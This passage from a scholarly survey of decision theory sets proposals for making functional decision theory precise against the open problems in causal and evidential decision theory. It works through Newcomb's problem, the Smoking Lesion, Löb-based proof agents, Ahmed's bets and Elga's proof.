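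The *collapse test* is whether the repaired theory still differs from EDT applied to policies, which are plans that assign an action to each thing the agent might observe. An agent who applies EDT this way picks the policy that would be the best news, given her credences before she observed anything. She needs no account of subjunctive dependence, and she agrees with FDT in most of the famous cases. In Mechanical Blackmail, for example, it is better news to be a refuser than a payer, since a reliable blackmailer leaves refusers alone. The two theories can disagree about the Smoking Lesion. If people whose policy is to smoke have the lesion more often, that policy is bad news, and on EDT the agent should refrain unless she already knows enough about her own tastes to discount this evidence. So if "dependence" only means what the agent would expect on learning her function's output, FDT is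 the same theory as EDT applied to policies.

### Imagining a different algorithm

One way out is to deny that the agent has to suppose anything impossible. Kocurek compares "my decision algorithm" with "the winner" in "If the winner had been a woman, she would have set a record." That sentence is naturally about a race that some woman won, not about the man who actually won being a woman. "My decision algorithm" is ambiguous in the same way. On the *de re* reading, it picks out the particular function that I in fact compute. On the *de dicto* reading, it picks out whichever function I compute. On the *de dicto* reading, "if my algorithm returned 'two boxes'" describes an ordinary possibility, because I could have computed a different function, even though no particular function can return anything except what it returns.

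Kocurek argues that this reading suits most people better anyway, because they do not know which function they compute. The impossible supposition matters only for an agent who meets a condition he calls Counterfactual Robustness, which requires that when she supposes her algorithm returns a certain option, she remains certain that it is the algorithm she actually has. For such an agent, given some modest assumptions, the two readings coincide. He thinks people rarely meet the condition, though someone might after years of therapy or a series of brain scans, and so might a decision theorist who is sure she would follow her favourite theory whatever it recommended.

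Schwarz had asked for something similar. He wondered why the agent does not simply suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in the present decision problem". Such agents are possible, and he does not see why it should matter if they don't follow FDT.

Yudkowsky and Soares rejected having the agent imagine that she uses a different function, because the predictor modelled the one she really uses. This objection seems answerable, since in the situation she imagines, she had the other function all along and the predictor modelled that one. But the imagined difference then has to begin before the prediction, and we need to know how far back it goes.

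The order of causes gives a reasonable answer. A lesion that the agent has had from birth comes before her algorithm and may help to shape it, so she would still have the lesion if she had a different algorithm. The prediction comes after the algorithm and results from it. Kocurek therefore describes the algorithm as a common cause of the decision and the prediction, and he thinks the *de dicto* reading is arguably enough for the verdicts that FDT's defenders want: take one box, smoke, and stay in Damascus. This reading passes the lesion test. It also passes the collapse test, because the agent asks what would be the case if she had another algorithm, not what she would learn from having it. If a predictor reads only the genes that shaped her algorithm, his prediction, like the lesion, would be the same if she had a different algorithm, so she should take both boxes.

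Verdicts about copies change, however. Suppose Ann and her psychological double choose in separate rooms whether to cooperate. If Ann had a different algorithm, her double would not, just as rewiring a calculator in Paris does nothing to one in Tokyo. Ann should therefore defect, whereas under the original theory she should cooperate. We could instead have her imagine that whatever made the two alike had made both different. But once we allow changes that far back, it is hard to see why an agent in the lesion case should not also imagine away the lesion. The new definition gives a welcome verdict in Schwarz's case of the man whose father followed FDT. If the son were the kind of person who has no children, his father would still have been the kind who does, so the son has no reason to have children for the sake of his own existence.

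In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) adds a variable for the agent's decision theory to an ordinary causal diagram. He likens it to FDT's function variable and to the "decision rule variable" that MacDermott and colleagues proposed in 2023. In his diagram of Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from this variable to the prediction, because the predictor might notice eye movements, neural activity or other things that the agent's way of deciding affects. His diagram of the Smoking Lesion has no arrow from the variable to the lesion.

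People can change the decision theory they follow, so we could measure the strength of the arrow. Let Δ be the increase in the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing if we switch everyone from EDT to CDT. Sjölander assumes that followers of EDT would take one box and followers of CDT two. If one box holds $x for certain and the other may hold $z, people do better on average under CDT when Δ is less than x/z, which is 0.1% for the usual prizes.

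| How the predictor works | Δ | Which theory earns more, and by how much |
|---|---|---|
| Looks only at age, sex and schooling | 0 | CDT, by $1,000 |
| Picks up very faint traces of how people decide | 0.001 | neither |
| Picks up clearer traces | 0.2 | EDT, by $199,000 |
| Is right about 99% of people under either theory | 0.98 | EDT, by $979,000 |

The advantage grows smoothly with Δ, so a tiny physical change in the predictor no longer shifts the advantage by $980,000, as it did in MacAskill's series of intermediate cases. We could also teach people a different decision theory and see whether the predictions change accordingly, a kind of experiment that Yudkowsky and Soares lack for mathematical facts.

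Sjölander, however, uses the measure to find which theory would do the most good if a policy-maker promoted it across a whole population. In his model people do not affect one another, so it makes no difference whether we change one person's theory or everyone's. It matters a great deal for Ann and her double, since both cooperate only if the change reaches both. The diagram does not settle which change Ann should imagine when choosing for herself.

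### Reinterpreting the sum

A computer program that can read its own source code may well meet Counterfactual Robustness, and the founders of FDT had such agents in mind. Kocurek offers a second proposal for these agents. He suggests that when we suppose something impossible, we shift the meaning of the words we use to state it. To suppose that 6288 + 1048 is 7337 is to consider an interpretation on which "6288 + 1048 = 7337" is true and ask what else is true on it.

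This gives Kocurek a reply to Schwarz's complaint that an agent who supposes an impossibility no longer has coherent credences. If she supposes "A and not A", she seems to give credence 1 to both A and its negation, but the laws of probability require these credences to add up to 1. Kocurek distinguishes the agent's "not", which her supposition can reinterpret, from the "not" of the theorist describing her, which keeps its classical meaning. The agent then gives credence 1 to "A and not A" in her sense and 0 in the theorist's sense. The laws of probability concern the theorist's sense, so she does not break them. This looks like a good reply, and it removes one reason for calling FDT incoherent.

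It does not tell us which interpretation to use. *Contaminated Worlds Theory*, an essay on the same problem, grants that such conditionals are not hard to model and says the difficulty is "what depends on what". Suppose that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. If we keep ordinary arithmetic, we can subtract 1048 from both sides and conclude that 6288 is not equal to itself. We could instead change addition for this one pair of numbers, or make every sum one higher. If we change only the one pair, a calculator still shows 7337 for 6288 + 1049, but if we change every sum, it shows 7338.

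Like that last calculator, a predictor with a rough model of the agent computes a function close to hers but not the same. Whether its prediction would have been different therefore depends on which reinterpretation we choose. Kocurek accepts that context decides which reinterpretations are reasonable, and that in a sense the problem remains. So his method passes the lesion test only if someone has already judged that lesions and predictors differ.

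He also suggests that artificial agents could learn which graphs earn the most utility across a range of typical situations, which might work better. The graph an agent uses doesn't affect whether it has a lesion, but it does affect what a predictor who studies it will predict, so training should favour the right arrows in both problems. Training would do this by comparing agents with different algorithms, which is the *de dicto* reading again.

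### Programs that prove things about themselves

Another approach defines subjunctive dependence as provable implication. It avoids questions of interpretation by giving the agent a complete mathematical description of its situation, in which the world is a program that includes the agent's own program. Before acting, the agent's program searches for proofs of sentences of the form "if I return A, the payoff is u". It then returns the A with the highest proven payoff.

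If Newcomb's predictor runs a copy of the agent's code, the proofs are short. The agent's program can substitute its own output for the predictor's and prove "if I return 'one box', the payoff is $1,000,000" and "if I return 'two boxes', the payoff is $1,000", so it returns "one box". The predictor's code can differ from the agent's, as long as the agent can prove that the two programs return the same thing.

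*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026), a post by an academic decision theorist, traces the history of related work on programs that can read each other's source code. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz had players submit such programs, which could cooperate only if their code was identical. Ten years later Barasz and colleagues removed that restriction in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. One of their programs, FairBot, cooperates exactly when it can prove that its opponent will cooperate.

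Two FairBots cooperate with each other instead of waiting forever, because of a theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955: if a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can prove S. Let S be "both FairBots cooperate". If S is provable, each program finds a proof that the other will cooperate and therefore cooperates, so S is true. The system can carry out this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it can prove S, and both programs cooperate. The argument uses only what each program does when it finds a proof, so the two programs' code can be quite different.

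The same theorem produces *spurious proofs*. Suppose a program can take $5 or $10, and let S be "if I return 'five', I get $5, and if I return 'ten', I get nothing".

1. If the program finds a proof of S, it returns "five", since that has the higher proven payoff.
2. The first half of S is then true, because the program gets $5.
3. The second half is true as well, because in formal logic an "if" sentence with a false first part always counts as true.
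4. So if S is provable, S is true. The system can prove this, and by Löb's theorem it can prove S.

If a program finds this proof first, it takes the $5 without having proved anything false. The problem is that the "if" of formal logic does not express what would have happened if the program had returned "ten".

A standard patch is to add a rule that if the program can prove it will not take some action, it immediately takes that action. A system that proves only truths can then never prove that the program will not take a given action. The argument above fails at its first step, because finding a proof of S now leads to "five" only if the new rule has not been triggered. To establish that, the system would have to prove its own consistency, and Gödel showed that no consistent system of this strength can. The patch works in idealised settings where the search for proofs has no time limit.

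Proof-based agents pass the lesion test in simple models. If nothing in the lesion's part of the world program refers to the agent's program, no proof connects them, and the agent smokes. But provability does not track which fact depends on which. If the agent could prove, from biology and its own code, that it returns "smoke" only if it has the lesion, this proof would connect smoking to cancer just as a proof connects one-boxing to the million in Newcomb's problem, and the agent would refrain. It behaves like an EDT agent who attends only to correlations without exceptions, so it fails the collapse test wherever a lesion-like correlation is provable. If the predictor has only a rough idea of how the agent thinks, there may be nothing the agent can prove about her, and then it has no verdict.

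### Arrows between logical facts

In *Operationalizing FDT*, Hebbar (2026) keeps the arrow diagrams and tries to explain where the arrows between logical facts come from. He first notes that setting a variable is ambiguous in such diagrams. In CDT, we can set an act in two ways. Both cut the arrows leading into the act and then condition on its taking place, but the second also discards any observations of things downstream of the act before conditioning. The two always agree in CDT because everything downstream of the act lies in the future, so we have no such observations to discard.

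A diagram of logical facts can include an observation for the agent to forget. In Parfit's hitchhiker, the driver rescues only those who will pay, so "I am in town" is downstream of "my algorithm pays". Once the hitchhiker reaches town, he has observed that he is there. If he keeps that observation, paying costs him money and gains him nothing. If he forgets it, an algorithm that pays is worth 1000 − 1 = 999 on Hebbar's scale and one that refuses is worth 0.

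Cutting the incoming arrows is also optional. Without the cut, the agent just conditions, as in EDT. Hebbar illustrates the cut's effect with a case he calls logical XOR blackmail. Early in life, an agent finds a proof that she will either die soon or set fire to $10, but not both. Burning the money is not upstream of her death, so it would not save her in any ordinary sense.

| | Keep downstream observations | Forget downstream observations |
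|---|---|---|
| Cut incoming arrows | does not pay the driver | pays the driver, keeps the $10 |
| Leave incoming arrows | does not pay the driver (this is EDT) | pays the driver, burns the $10 |

The two right-hand variants show that, in a diagram, the collapse test comes down to whether the incoming arrows are removed. The lower variant is a kind of EDT that forgets, and it differs from FDT only in leaving those arrows in place. FDT therefore needs there to be a fact about which arrows are incoming. Hebbar is unsure which of the two he prefers.

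He proposes to infer the direction of the arrows from patterns of conditional independence, as statisticians do for causes. Suppose that a persuasive essay makes its readers more likely to smoke, and that chance decides who reads it. Readers are then no more likely than anyone else to have the lesion. Among smokers, though, readers are less likely to have it, because the essay already explains why they smoke. This pattern indicates that the arrow runs from lesion to choice. Now suppose that an essay makes its readers more likely to take both boxes. A good predictor will expect two-boxing from readers more often, but once we know what someone's algorithm returns, knowing whether she read the essay doesn't help us guess the prediction. Here the arrow runs from the algorithm to the prediction. If patterns like these held for logical facts too, the lesion test would have an exact answer.

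However, an agent who already knows the facts gives them credences of 0 or 1, which leaves no patterns to find. Hebbar considers three remedies. The agent could return to an earlier state of her beliefs. She could use a *logical inductor*, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims and improves them over time, and go back to an earlier step. Or she could count two facts as linked if the shortest proof of both together is shorter than their separate proofs combined, and extend this idea to arguments that fall short of proof. The last remedy works even for facts she knows. But a reader of the post pointed out that it can show only that one fact supports another, never that one counts against another, since having a proof of A cannot make B harder to prove.

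In practice, Hebbar starts from an intuitive guess at the graph, checks it against the patterns, and revises it until they match. He says a proper formalisation would remove the need for this guess. Several graphs can also fit the same patterns but give different results when we set a variable. He expects real situations to be rich enough to rule out all but one.

His version can also lead to double counting. An FDT agent credits her choice with what all her copies do. If she also treats her own existence as evidence that there are many copies, she counts them twice. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, a coin toss decides whether she is woken once (heads) or twice (tails), and she cannot remember earlier wakings. If she bets on tails each time she wakes, fair odds are 2 to 1, but double counting leads her to accept 4 to 1. Hebbar avoids this by having her update only on reasoning, never on observations.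 She can then learn the answer to a sum by working it out in her head but not by reading it off a calculator, a boundary he calls "arbitrary and ugly".

The patch also bears on the collapse test. Hebbar suggests that an agent who never updates on observations could hardly come to know that she will either die or burn $10 unless one really depended on the other. If so, the case that separates FDT from its evidential counterpart might never arise. The Smoking Lesion would be the natural replacement, but he finds it "extremely confusing" and takes no position even on whether a reasonable agent could face it.

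### Equivalences that an agent can check

*Pragmatic FDT* drops the attempt to define when two algorithms are the same and asks instead whether the agent can establish a useful equivalence between them. Two functions are *isomorphic* if we can turn one into the other by relabelling inputs and outputs. MacAskill's two calculators are isomorphic because we can do this just by adding or removing minus signs, whatever the foreign sign means. The relabelling may be partial, so two negotiators might be equivalent only in how they respond to a low offer.

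The agent then decides in four steps:

1. She works out the best option by CDT and its expected utility. This is her baseline.
2. She looks for isomorphisms between her own decision process and other parts of the world.
3. For each one, she finds the most profitable way to decide if the other process decides likewise. She weights this by her credence that the isomorphism is real, and uses the causal baseline for the rest.
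4. She adopts the best result if it beats the baseline, and otherwise does what CDT recommends.

She identifies isomorphisms by ordinary means, such as comparing code, testing two systems on many inputs to see whether their outputs ever differ, or running randomised trials on someone who claims to predict people. A process in the US economy that happened to match her brain would make no difference unless she could find it and profit from it.

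The lesion test now has a clear result. If the predictor simulates the agent, she takes one box. If he checks a gene that correlates with two-boxing 99.9% of the time, she takes both. She smokes for the same reason. This result depends on the standard of evidence, under which she would need to see the gene change with people's decisions. The definition of an isomorphism is not enough by itself, since we could easily label the two forms of the gene "one box" and "two boxes". The standard of evidence is effectively causal, which makes the theory very different from EDT.

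As stated, though, the four steps do not always settle what to do. Suppose the agent knows the predictor runs a perfect copy of her, so one-boxing is worth $1,000,000. Her baseline is the causal value of two-boxing, which is $1,000 plus $1,000,000 times her credence that the box is full. If she is sure she will take one box, that credence is 1 and the baseline is $1,001,000, so she should take both. If she is sure she will take both, the credence is 0 and the baseline is $1,000, so she should take one. The author clearly intends one-boxing, but the rule needs another clause specifying which credence goes into the baseline.

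Judgment is also needed when the predictor is a perceptive person with a good sense of what others will do. The author grants that her prediction has a real connection to the agent's reasoning, but concludes that the agent should usually take both boxes. Yet if trials showed that she was right 60% of the time because she tracked people's reasoning, one-boxing would have an expected value of $600,000 and two-boxing $401,000. It is hard to see how the four steps lead to two-boxing here unless the connection is extremely weak.

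### Whether the theory got narrower

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026), the agent's designers specify the dependence themselves. Their program scores whole policies and assumes the worst where it cannot assign probabilities. In their version of Newcomb's problem, one box holds $1 and the other holds $10 or nothing. A predictor with accuracy α reads the probability p with which the agent's policy takes only the second box, and predicts one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). The average payoff in dollars is ten times that probability plus 1 − p, so it rises with p when α is above 0.55. In simulations, the program took one box above that threshold and both boxes below it.

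An agent who applied EDT to policies would get the same numbers. Aryal and colleagues say their program one-boxes for the right reason and an EDT agent does not. But the program is given the payoffs, the accuracy and the formula for the prediction, and it has nothing to learn. To run it on the Smoking Lesion, its designers would first have to decide whether the lesion depends on the agent's policy.

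One commenter on MIRI's page about FDT would not count this as a defect. He suggests that FDT is a way of writing down problems that contain good predictors, which standard methods can then solve, rather than a rival to other decision theories. On this view, whoever poses a problem has to state what depends on the agent's algorithm, just as they have to state the prizes.

The proposals differ in how much they need to be told, and the differences show in their verdicts.

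| | Predictor runs the agent's code | Perceptive human predictor | Smoking Lesion | Exact copy in another room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagine a different algorithm | one box | one box, if she is accurate enough | smoke | defect |
| Prove what follows from one's output | one box | often no verdict | smoke, unless a link is provable | cooperate |
| Logical graph, cutting and forgetting | one box | depends on the graph | left open | cooperate |
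| Checkable equivalences | one box | usually two boxes | smoke | cooperate |

The definitions all give the same result when the predictor runs the agent's code, where the charge of indeterminacy was already weakest. They differ on the perceptive human, although she is closer to how anyone could actually predict a person's choice. The accounts based on proof-based agents and checkable equivalences seem to have gained precision by applying FDT to fewer problems, leaving the rest to CDT or without an answer. The *de dicto* reading covers more, because it needs only ordinary facts about what would have happened if the agent had been different. However, it loses the link between copies, and FDT's original example of subjunctive dependence was two calculators that show the same sum.

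If the commenter is right that the problem should specify the dependence, the usual statement of Newcomb's problem is incomplete, since it leaves out how the predictor works. EDT and CDT seem not to need this detail, since an evidentialist needs to know only how accurate the predictor is, and a causal decision theorist only whether the contents of the boxes are already fixed.

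## How exact causal and evidential decision theory are

Defenders of FDT can reply that its rivals are unfinished too. EDT requires an agent to have credences conditional on each of her options, and she may not have them. CDT requires her to know what would happen if she acted differently, and philosophers still disagree about what makes such claims true. Yudkowsky and Soares also claim that CDT, like FDT, has agents imagine impossibilities, but Schwarz denies this of CDT. How much this reply helps FDT depends on which verdicts the gaps affect.

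### Several formulas for CDT

The slogan that an agent should choose the option with the best expected causal results is inexact. In "Counterfactual Decision Theory" (2023), Brian Hedden imagines someone who wants a window broken and doesn't care how. Another person's rock is already in the air and will break it if she does nothing. If she throws too, her rock will knock the other one aside and break the window. Her throw would cause the result she wants, but it would be wasted effort. Gallow replies, in "Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory", that causal decision theorists have mostly meant something else by "causal". Their formulas count only what her choice makes a difference to, and the window will break whether or not she throws. On every published version of causal decision theory, she should not throw.

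Allan Gibbard and William Harper (1978), building on work by Robert Stalnaker, formulated CDT using *counterfactuals*, conditionals about what would happen if something else were the case. They weight the value of each outcome by the agent's credence that it would result if she chose the option. David Lewis (1981) used *dependency hypotheses*, each of which specifies, for every option, how likely each outcome would be if the agent chose it. Newcomb's problem has two, "box B is full whatever I do" and "box B is empty whatever I do". The agent works out what an option is worth on each hypothesis and weights the results by her credences in the hypotheses.

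James Joyce (1999) used *imaging*, which starts from credences in complete possible worlds. To suppose that she takes both boxes, the agent moves her credence in each world where she takes one box to the world that would have been actual if she had taken both. Credence in worlds with a full box moves to other worlds with a full box, so her confidence that it is full doesn't change. Interventions on graphs serve the same purpose. Sjölander makes them exact by writing an equation for each variable and replacing the act's equation with one that sets it to the chosen act.

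Gallow proves that the formulas of Gibbard and Harper, Lewis, and Joyce agree on the value of every option under certain conditions, mainly that there is always a fact about what would result from each option. Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, thinks it is still open whether all accounts of imaging are equivalent in general. On any of these formulas, though, an agent should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and smoke in the Smoking Lesion.

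Versions of causal decision theory can disagree when chance is involved. Suppose someone offers, for $100, a bet that pays $1 if a coin lands heads. Taking it means losing either $99 or $100. If there is no fact about how the coin would have landed, an agent should give no credence to "if I took the bet, I would lose $99" and none to "if I took the bet, I would lose $100". On Gibbard and Harper's formula, the bet is then worth zero, the same as declining, so she may take it. Lewis's formula avoids this absurd result because it needs only the chance of heads. Joyce doubted that even the chances always have definite values. He asked what the chance is that, if you had one more child than you ever actually have, she would become a dentist, and he thought there was no answer. His own theory allows for such cases, but in them it only sets limits on the agent's probabilities.

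Jordan Howard Sobel sometimes put causation into the conditional, so that "if A, then w" is true of a merely possible world w only if w would come about as a causal consequence of A. Schwarz, in *Sobel's strictly causal decision theory*, argues that this either makes no difference or does harm. If every world that would come about counts as a causal consequence, the formula is the same as Gibbard and Harper's. If some do not count, the weights add up to less than 1, and the option's value shrinks towards zero. On the strictest reading, no merely possible world counts, because most of what happens in it, including its entire past, is not a consequence of the act. Each option's value is then multiplied by the agent's credence that she will choose it. If she can have either $1 or 50 cents, and is 90% sure that she will take the 50 cents, the dollar is worth 10 cents and the 50 cents is worth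 45. (Schwarz gives 40, which must be a slip.) As Schwarz says, Sobel cannot have meant this.

### Ahmed's bets

Differences like these don't change CDT's familiar verdicts. Deterministic laws of nature are a bigger problem because they require a choice about what to hold fixed.

Counterfactuals have more than one reading. McNamara, in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, borrows an example from Frank Jackson in which Fred teeters on a roof and then steps back. "If he had jumped, he would have died" sounds true, because there was no net. But someone who knows that Fred would only jump into a net can say, just as plausibly, "if he had jumped, he would have lived". CDT needs the first reading, which holds the past fixed. On the second, an agent who took both boxes could say that box B would have been full if she had taken only that box, and CDT would recommend one-boxing.

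If the laws are deterministic, however, the past and the laws together settle what the agent does. If she had acted differently, either the past would have been different or a law would have been broken. On Lewis's account, the most similar world in which she acts differently has the same past until shortly before the act, when a small "miracle" breaks one of our laws. On Cian Dorr's (2016) account, our laws hold throughout, and microscopic details of the past differ all the way back, with no noticeable effect until the choice.

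Ahmed turned this into a pair of bets. In the bet on the laws, an agent is almost certain that a particular deterministic theory is true. She must take either a bet that pays $1 if it is true or a bet that pays $1 if it is false. It seems obvious that she should bet on the theory. On Lewis's account of counterfactuals, though, the payoffs are as follows:

| What is actually the case | If she bet for the theory | If she bet against it |
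|---|---|---|
| The theory is true and she bets for it | $1 | $1, since a miracle would have made it false |
| The theory is true and she bets against it | $0, since a miracle would have made it false | $0 |
| The theory is false and would be whatever she did | $0 | $1 |

Betting against the theory is never worse and sometimes better. If she is 99% sure of the theory and certain that she will bet for it, betting for it is worth 99 cents and betting against it is worth $1.

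The bet on the past uses a detailed claim H about the state of the world long ago. The theory implies that the agent takes bet A if H is true and bet B if H is false.

| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | wins $1 | loses $10 |
| Bet B | wins $10 | loses $1 |

She can be almost sure that she will win $1 if she takes A and lose $1 if she takes B. On Lewis's account she has no influence over H, so B is $9 better whether or not H is true, and under CDT she should take it. On Dorr's account, H would be true if she took A and false if she took B, so she should take A. The same CDT formula therefore gives opposite verdicts depending on which theory of counterfactuals is used.

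Ahmed and McNamara find it clear that she should take A. Schwarz, in *Fixing the Past and the Laws*, shares Ahmed's intuition about the laws but not this one. He thinks the bet on the past looks like Newcomb's problem with H as the prediction, and he leans towards the option that is better either way. He also suspects that how the story is told affects people's reactions. If whoever offers the bets settles them by watching which one the agent takes, her payoff depends on her act, and a causal decision theorist can recommend A. Gallow removes this complication by having an omniscient deity offer the bets and pay out in the afterlife.

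Dorr's account gives Ahmed the verdicts he wants in both bets, but Schwarz points out that it has the opposite problem. Suppose someone is convinced of a very specific hypothesis about the past and wants to give a true answer when asked about it. If she plans to affirm it, Dorr's account implies that the past would have been slightly different if she had denied it, and her denial would have been true.

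### Elga's proof

Adam Elga proves in *Confession of a causal decision theorist* (2022) that no theory of counterfactuals can fix this by giving the sensible verdict about the laws while still recommending two boxes.

His agent can raise her hand or keep it down, and she faces two problems. In the first, she wins a prize if she raises her hand and the theory is true, or if she keeps it down and the theory is false. The second is a Newcomb problem with the past as the predictor. Here H is the claim that the past was such that, given the theory, she raises her hand. She receives $1,000,000 if H is true, whatever she does, and another $1,000 if she keeps her hand down. Causal decision theorists want her to raise her hand in the first problem and keep it down in the second. In the version of the proof that Fusco restates, the reasoning comes to this:

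1. If she raises her hand, the theory can be true only if H is true, since otherwise the theory implies that she keeps it down. So on the supposition that she raises it, the theory is at most as probable as H.
2. Keeping her hand down must be right in the Newcomb problem however small the extra prize is. So H must be at least as probable on the supposition that she keeps it down as on the supposition that she raises it.
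3. If she keeps her hand down and H is true, the theory is false. So on the supposition that she keeps it down, the theory's falsity is at least as probable as H.
4. Therefore the theory's falsity, supposing that she keeps her hand down, is at least as probable as its truth, supposing that she raises it. Keeping her hand down is at least as good in the first problem too.

The proof applies to any theory that evaluates an option by supposing it, revising the agent's credences and taking the weighted average. This includes EDT and every version of CDT above, but evidentialists can reject step 2, because they don't think she should give up good news about the million for $1,000. Elga concludes that causal decision theorists must drop one of the two verdicts or stop using theories of this kind.

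### Repairs

McNamara's repair lets what we hold fixed depend on context. "If Caesar had fought in Korea, he would have used nuclear weapons" can be true when the topic is modern warfare, and "he would have used catapults" can be true when the topic is Caesar's own army. Similarly, McNamara thinks, a decision raises a question, usually the one whose possible answers are the columns of its payoff table. We hold the answer fixed as long as the agent cannot affect it. Newcomb's problem raises the question of whether box B is full, so the agent should take both boxes. The bet on the laws raises the question of whether the theory is true, so the agent should bet that it is.

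Two equally good tables describe the bet on the past. One is the table above, which favours B. The other has a column for "the theory is true", in which A wins $1 and B loses $1, and it favours A as long as the agent is more than 9/11 sure of the theory. McNamara says that the decision raises the questions behind both tables, but that the agent cannot hold both answers fixed, because some combinations of answers rule out one of her options, so she holds neither fixed. His formula then gives every option the same value as EDT does, and she takes A.

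This delivers the verdicts he wants, but makes them depend on which questions a decision raises. His rule that the agent must not be able to affect the answer excludes some bad tables, such as a table for Newcomb's problem with columns for whether the predictor was right, since the agent's choice affects that. The rule does not seem to exclude a column for "the theory is true" when the predictor calculates her choice from deterministic laws. If that column is legitimate, Newcomb's problem with such a predictor also has two good tables, and McNamara's agent should take one box. Elga's proof implies that he has to give up two-boxing in at least one case.

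Fusco tries to keep both verdicts by arguing that the agent has different credences in the two problems, because the prizes are evidence about what she will do. An agent who learns that a bet on the theory is on offer may become confident that she will raise her hand, and so that H is true, while an agent who learns of the extra $1,000 may become confident of the opposite. In Fusco's example, a reliable predictor leaves $10 in Hoboken if she expects a man to stay there, or $15 in Secaucus if she expects him to go. If he is 75% confident that she expected him to stay, staying is worth $7.50 and going is worth $3.75, and the more confident he gets, the better staying looks. In a Newcomb problem about the same two towns, he should go whatever he expects. He starts with the same credences in both cases and reasonably ends up acting on different ones. Fusco says Elga's proof only excludes choosing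 both ways with a single set of credences.

This point about credences is correct, but it does not seem to rescue the bet on the laws. Fusco also holds that keeping the hand down is better in the Newcomb problem whatever the agent thinks she will do. If so, step 2 holds for any credences, including those she has when she bets on the theory, and the other steps need only those credences. To avoid the conclusion, the agent would have to reject step 1 or step 3 and, when supposing an act, give some credence to a combination she knows is impossible.

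Some philosophers accept something like this. In *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, Gallow offers a theory on which neither the laws nor the initial conditions would have been different if the agent had chosen differently. The agent can then bet on the theory and also take B in the bet on the past. But a different choice is impossible given the same laws and initial conditions. So Gallow must either deny that things that would each have been true would always have been true together, or allow that an impossible situation would have obtained. Schwarz is not convinced, as he explains in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*. He himself once suggested using impossible worlds to get the right verdict about the laws, and he says that Williamson and Sandgren develop this proposal in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* (2021).

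Yudkowsky and Soares claim that CDT agents imagine impossibilities. This is true of a version of CDT with impossible worlds, but for more ordinary versions it depends on the kind of impossibility. Even if the past and the laws of nature entail that an agent raises her hand, it is not contradictory for her to keep it down, because the past or the laws could have been different. But no change in history or physics could make a function that returns "one box" return "two boxes". Unlike an FDT agent, a CDT agent who knows her own source code does not have to imagine this, even though her code settles her act. Intervening on the act cuts the arrow from the code to the act, so she only has to imagine her body doing something the code did not return, as when a fault makes a robot drop a cup. Schwarz considers supposition fairly well understood for particular events at particular times, and he seems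 right to deny that CDT agents imagine impossibilities in nearly all choices.

Hedden proposes that we stop talking about causation and evaluate acts by what would happen if the agent performed them. Gallow replies that the founders of CDT already did this, and that Hedden's preferred formula is Gibbard and Harper's. Hedden and Gallow do disagree about a variant of the bet on the past with the same prizes, in which the agent bets on whether the initial state of the universe and the laws, *whatever the laws are*, entail that she takes A. Suppose she takes B. On Lewis's account, if she had taken A, a miracle would have broken one of our laws. Hedden thinks that the laws would then have been ours with an exception written in for that moment, so they would have entailed that she takes A, and she would have won $1. Gallow answers that Lewis counted only regularities as laws and a single exception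 is not a regularity, so the laws would have left her choice open and she would have lost $10.

If Hedden is right, A wins $1 and B loses $1, so she should take A. If Gallow is right, A wins $1 only if she is going to take it anyway, and otherwise loses $10. If her credence that she will take A is p, then A is worth p − 10(1 − p) and B is worth −1, so she should take A only if p is above 9/11, or about 82%. Her decision depends on whether a law of nature can contain an exception for a single moment.

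Another response is to accept that CDT gives no verdict about such bets. Schwarz now leans this way, because he suspects that the operation of supposing an act is undefined in these cases. Brian Skyrms's version of CDT already gives no verdict in some of them. His dependency hypotheses describe everything relevant outside the agent's influence. If this includes both the past and the laws, a hypothesis can entail that the agent takes one option, and the formula then has no value for the other. McNamara and Hedden think Lewis's version has the same defect. Gallow disagrees, because Lewis required every dependency hypothesis to be compatible with every option.

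### What an agent expects of herself

EDT avoids these disputes because it uses only the agent's credences, not claims about what would have happened. But her credences conditional on an act A are calculated by dividing by P(A), her credence that she will do A, so they are undefined if she is certain that she will not. An agent who is sure that she will take one box cannot use the formula to compare that with taking both. We can extend the definition by treating conditional credences as basic, but the laws of probability then do not determine how likely she should think it is that the opaque box is full, given that she takes both.

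Very small probabilities cause a related problem. Suppose the agent is almost sure that she will take one box and thinks that she would take both only by a slip that no predictor could foresee. Given that she takes both, box B is almost certainly full, so on EDT taking both is worth nearly $1,001,000 and she should do it.

Lewis's version of CDT also uses credences conditional on the act, so he admitted that it gives no verdict on an act with credence zero. Gibbard and Harper's version does not have this gap, since someone can have a view about what would happen if she did something she is certain she will not do.

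The usual statement of Newcomb's problem excludes such slips only if the predictor is 99% accurate about each choice separately. Fusco quotes Stalnaker's recollection that when he first encountered the problem, he assumed nearly everyone would take both boxes, so a predictor could be right about 90% of the time by always predicting that. Such a predictor always leaves box B empty, so an evidentialist should take both boxes and collect $1,000, even if the predictor is right 99% of the time overall.

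EDT's verdict in the Smoking Lesion depends even more on self-knowledge. The statement that nine in ten smokers and one in ten non-smokers have the lesion describes a population, whereas EDT uses the agent's own credences, and Sjölander complains that decision theorists often blur this distinction. Eells's tickle defence relies on it. He argued that the lesion can influence a rational agent's choice only through her beliefs and desires, which she can know before she chooses. Imagine 1,000 people in whom the lesion always produces a craving and nothing else does:

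| | Smoke | Do not smoke |
|---|---|---|
| Craving, so lesion | 450 | 50 |
| No craving, so no lesion | 50 | 450 |

These numbers match the population above. But an agent who notices a craving already knows that she has the lesion, so smoking is worth $11,000 to her and refraining $10,000. If she notices no craving, smoking is worth $991,000 and refraining $990,000. She should smoke in both cases, as CDT also recommends.

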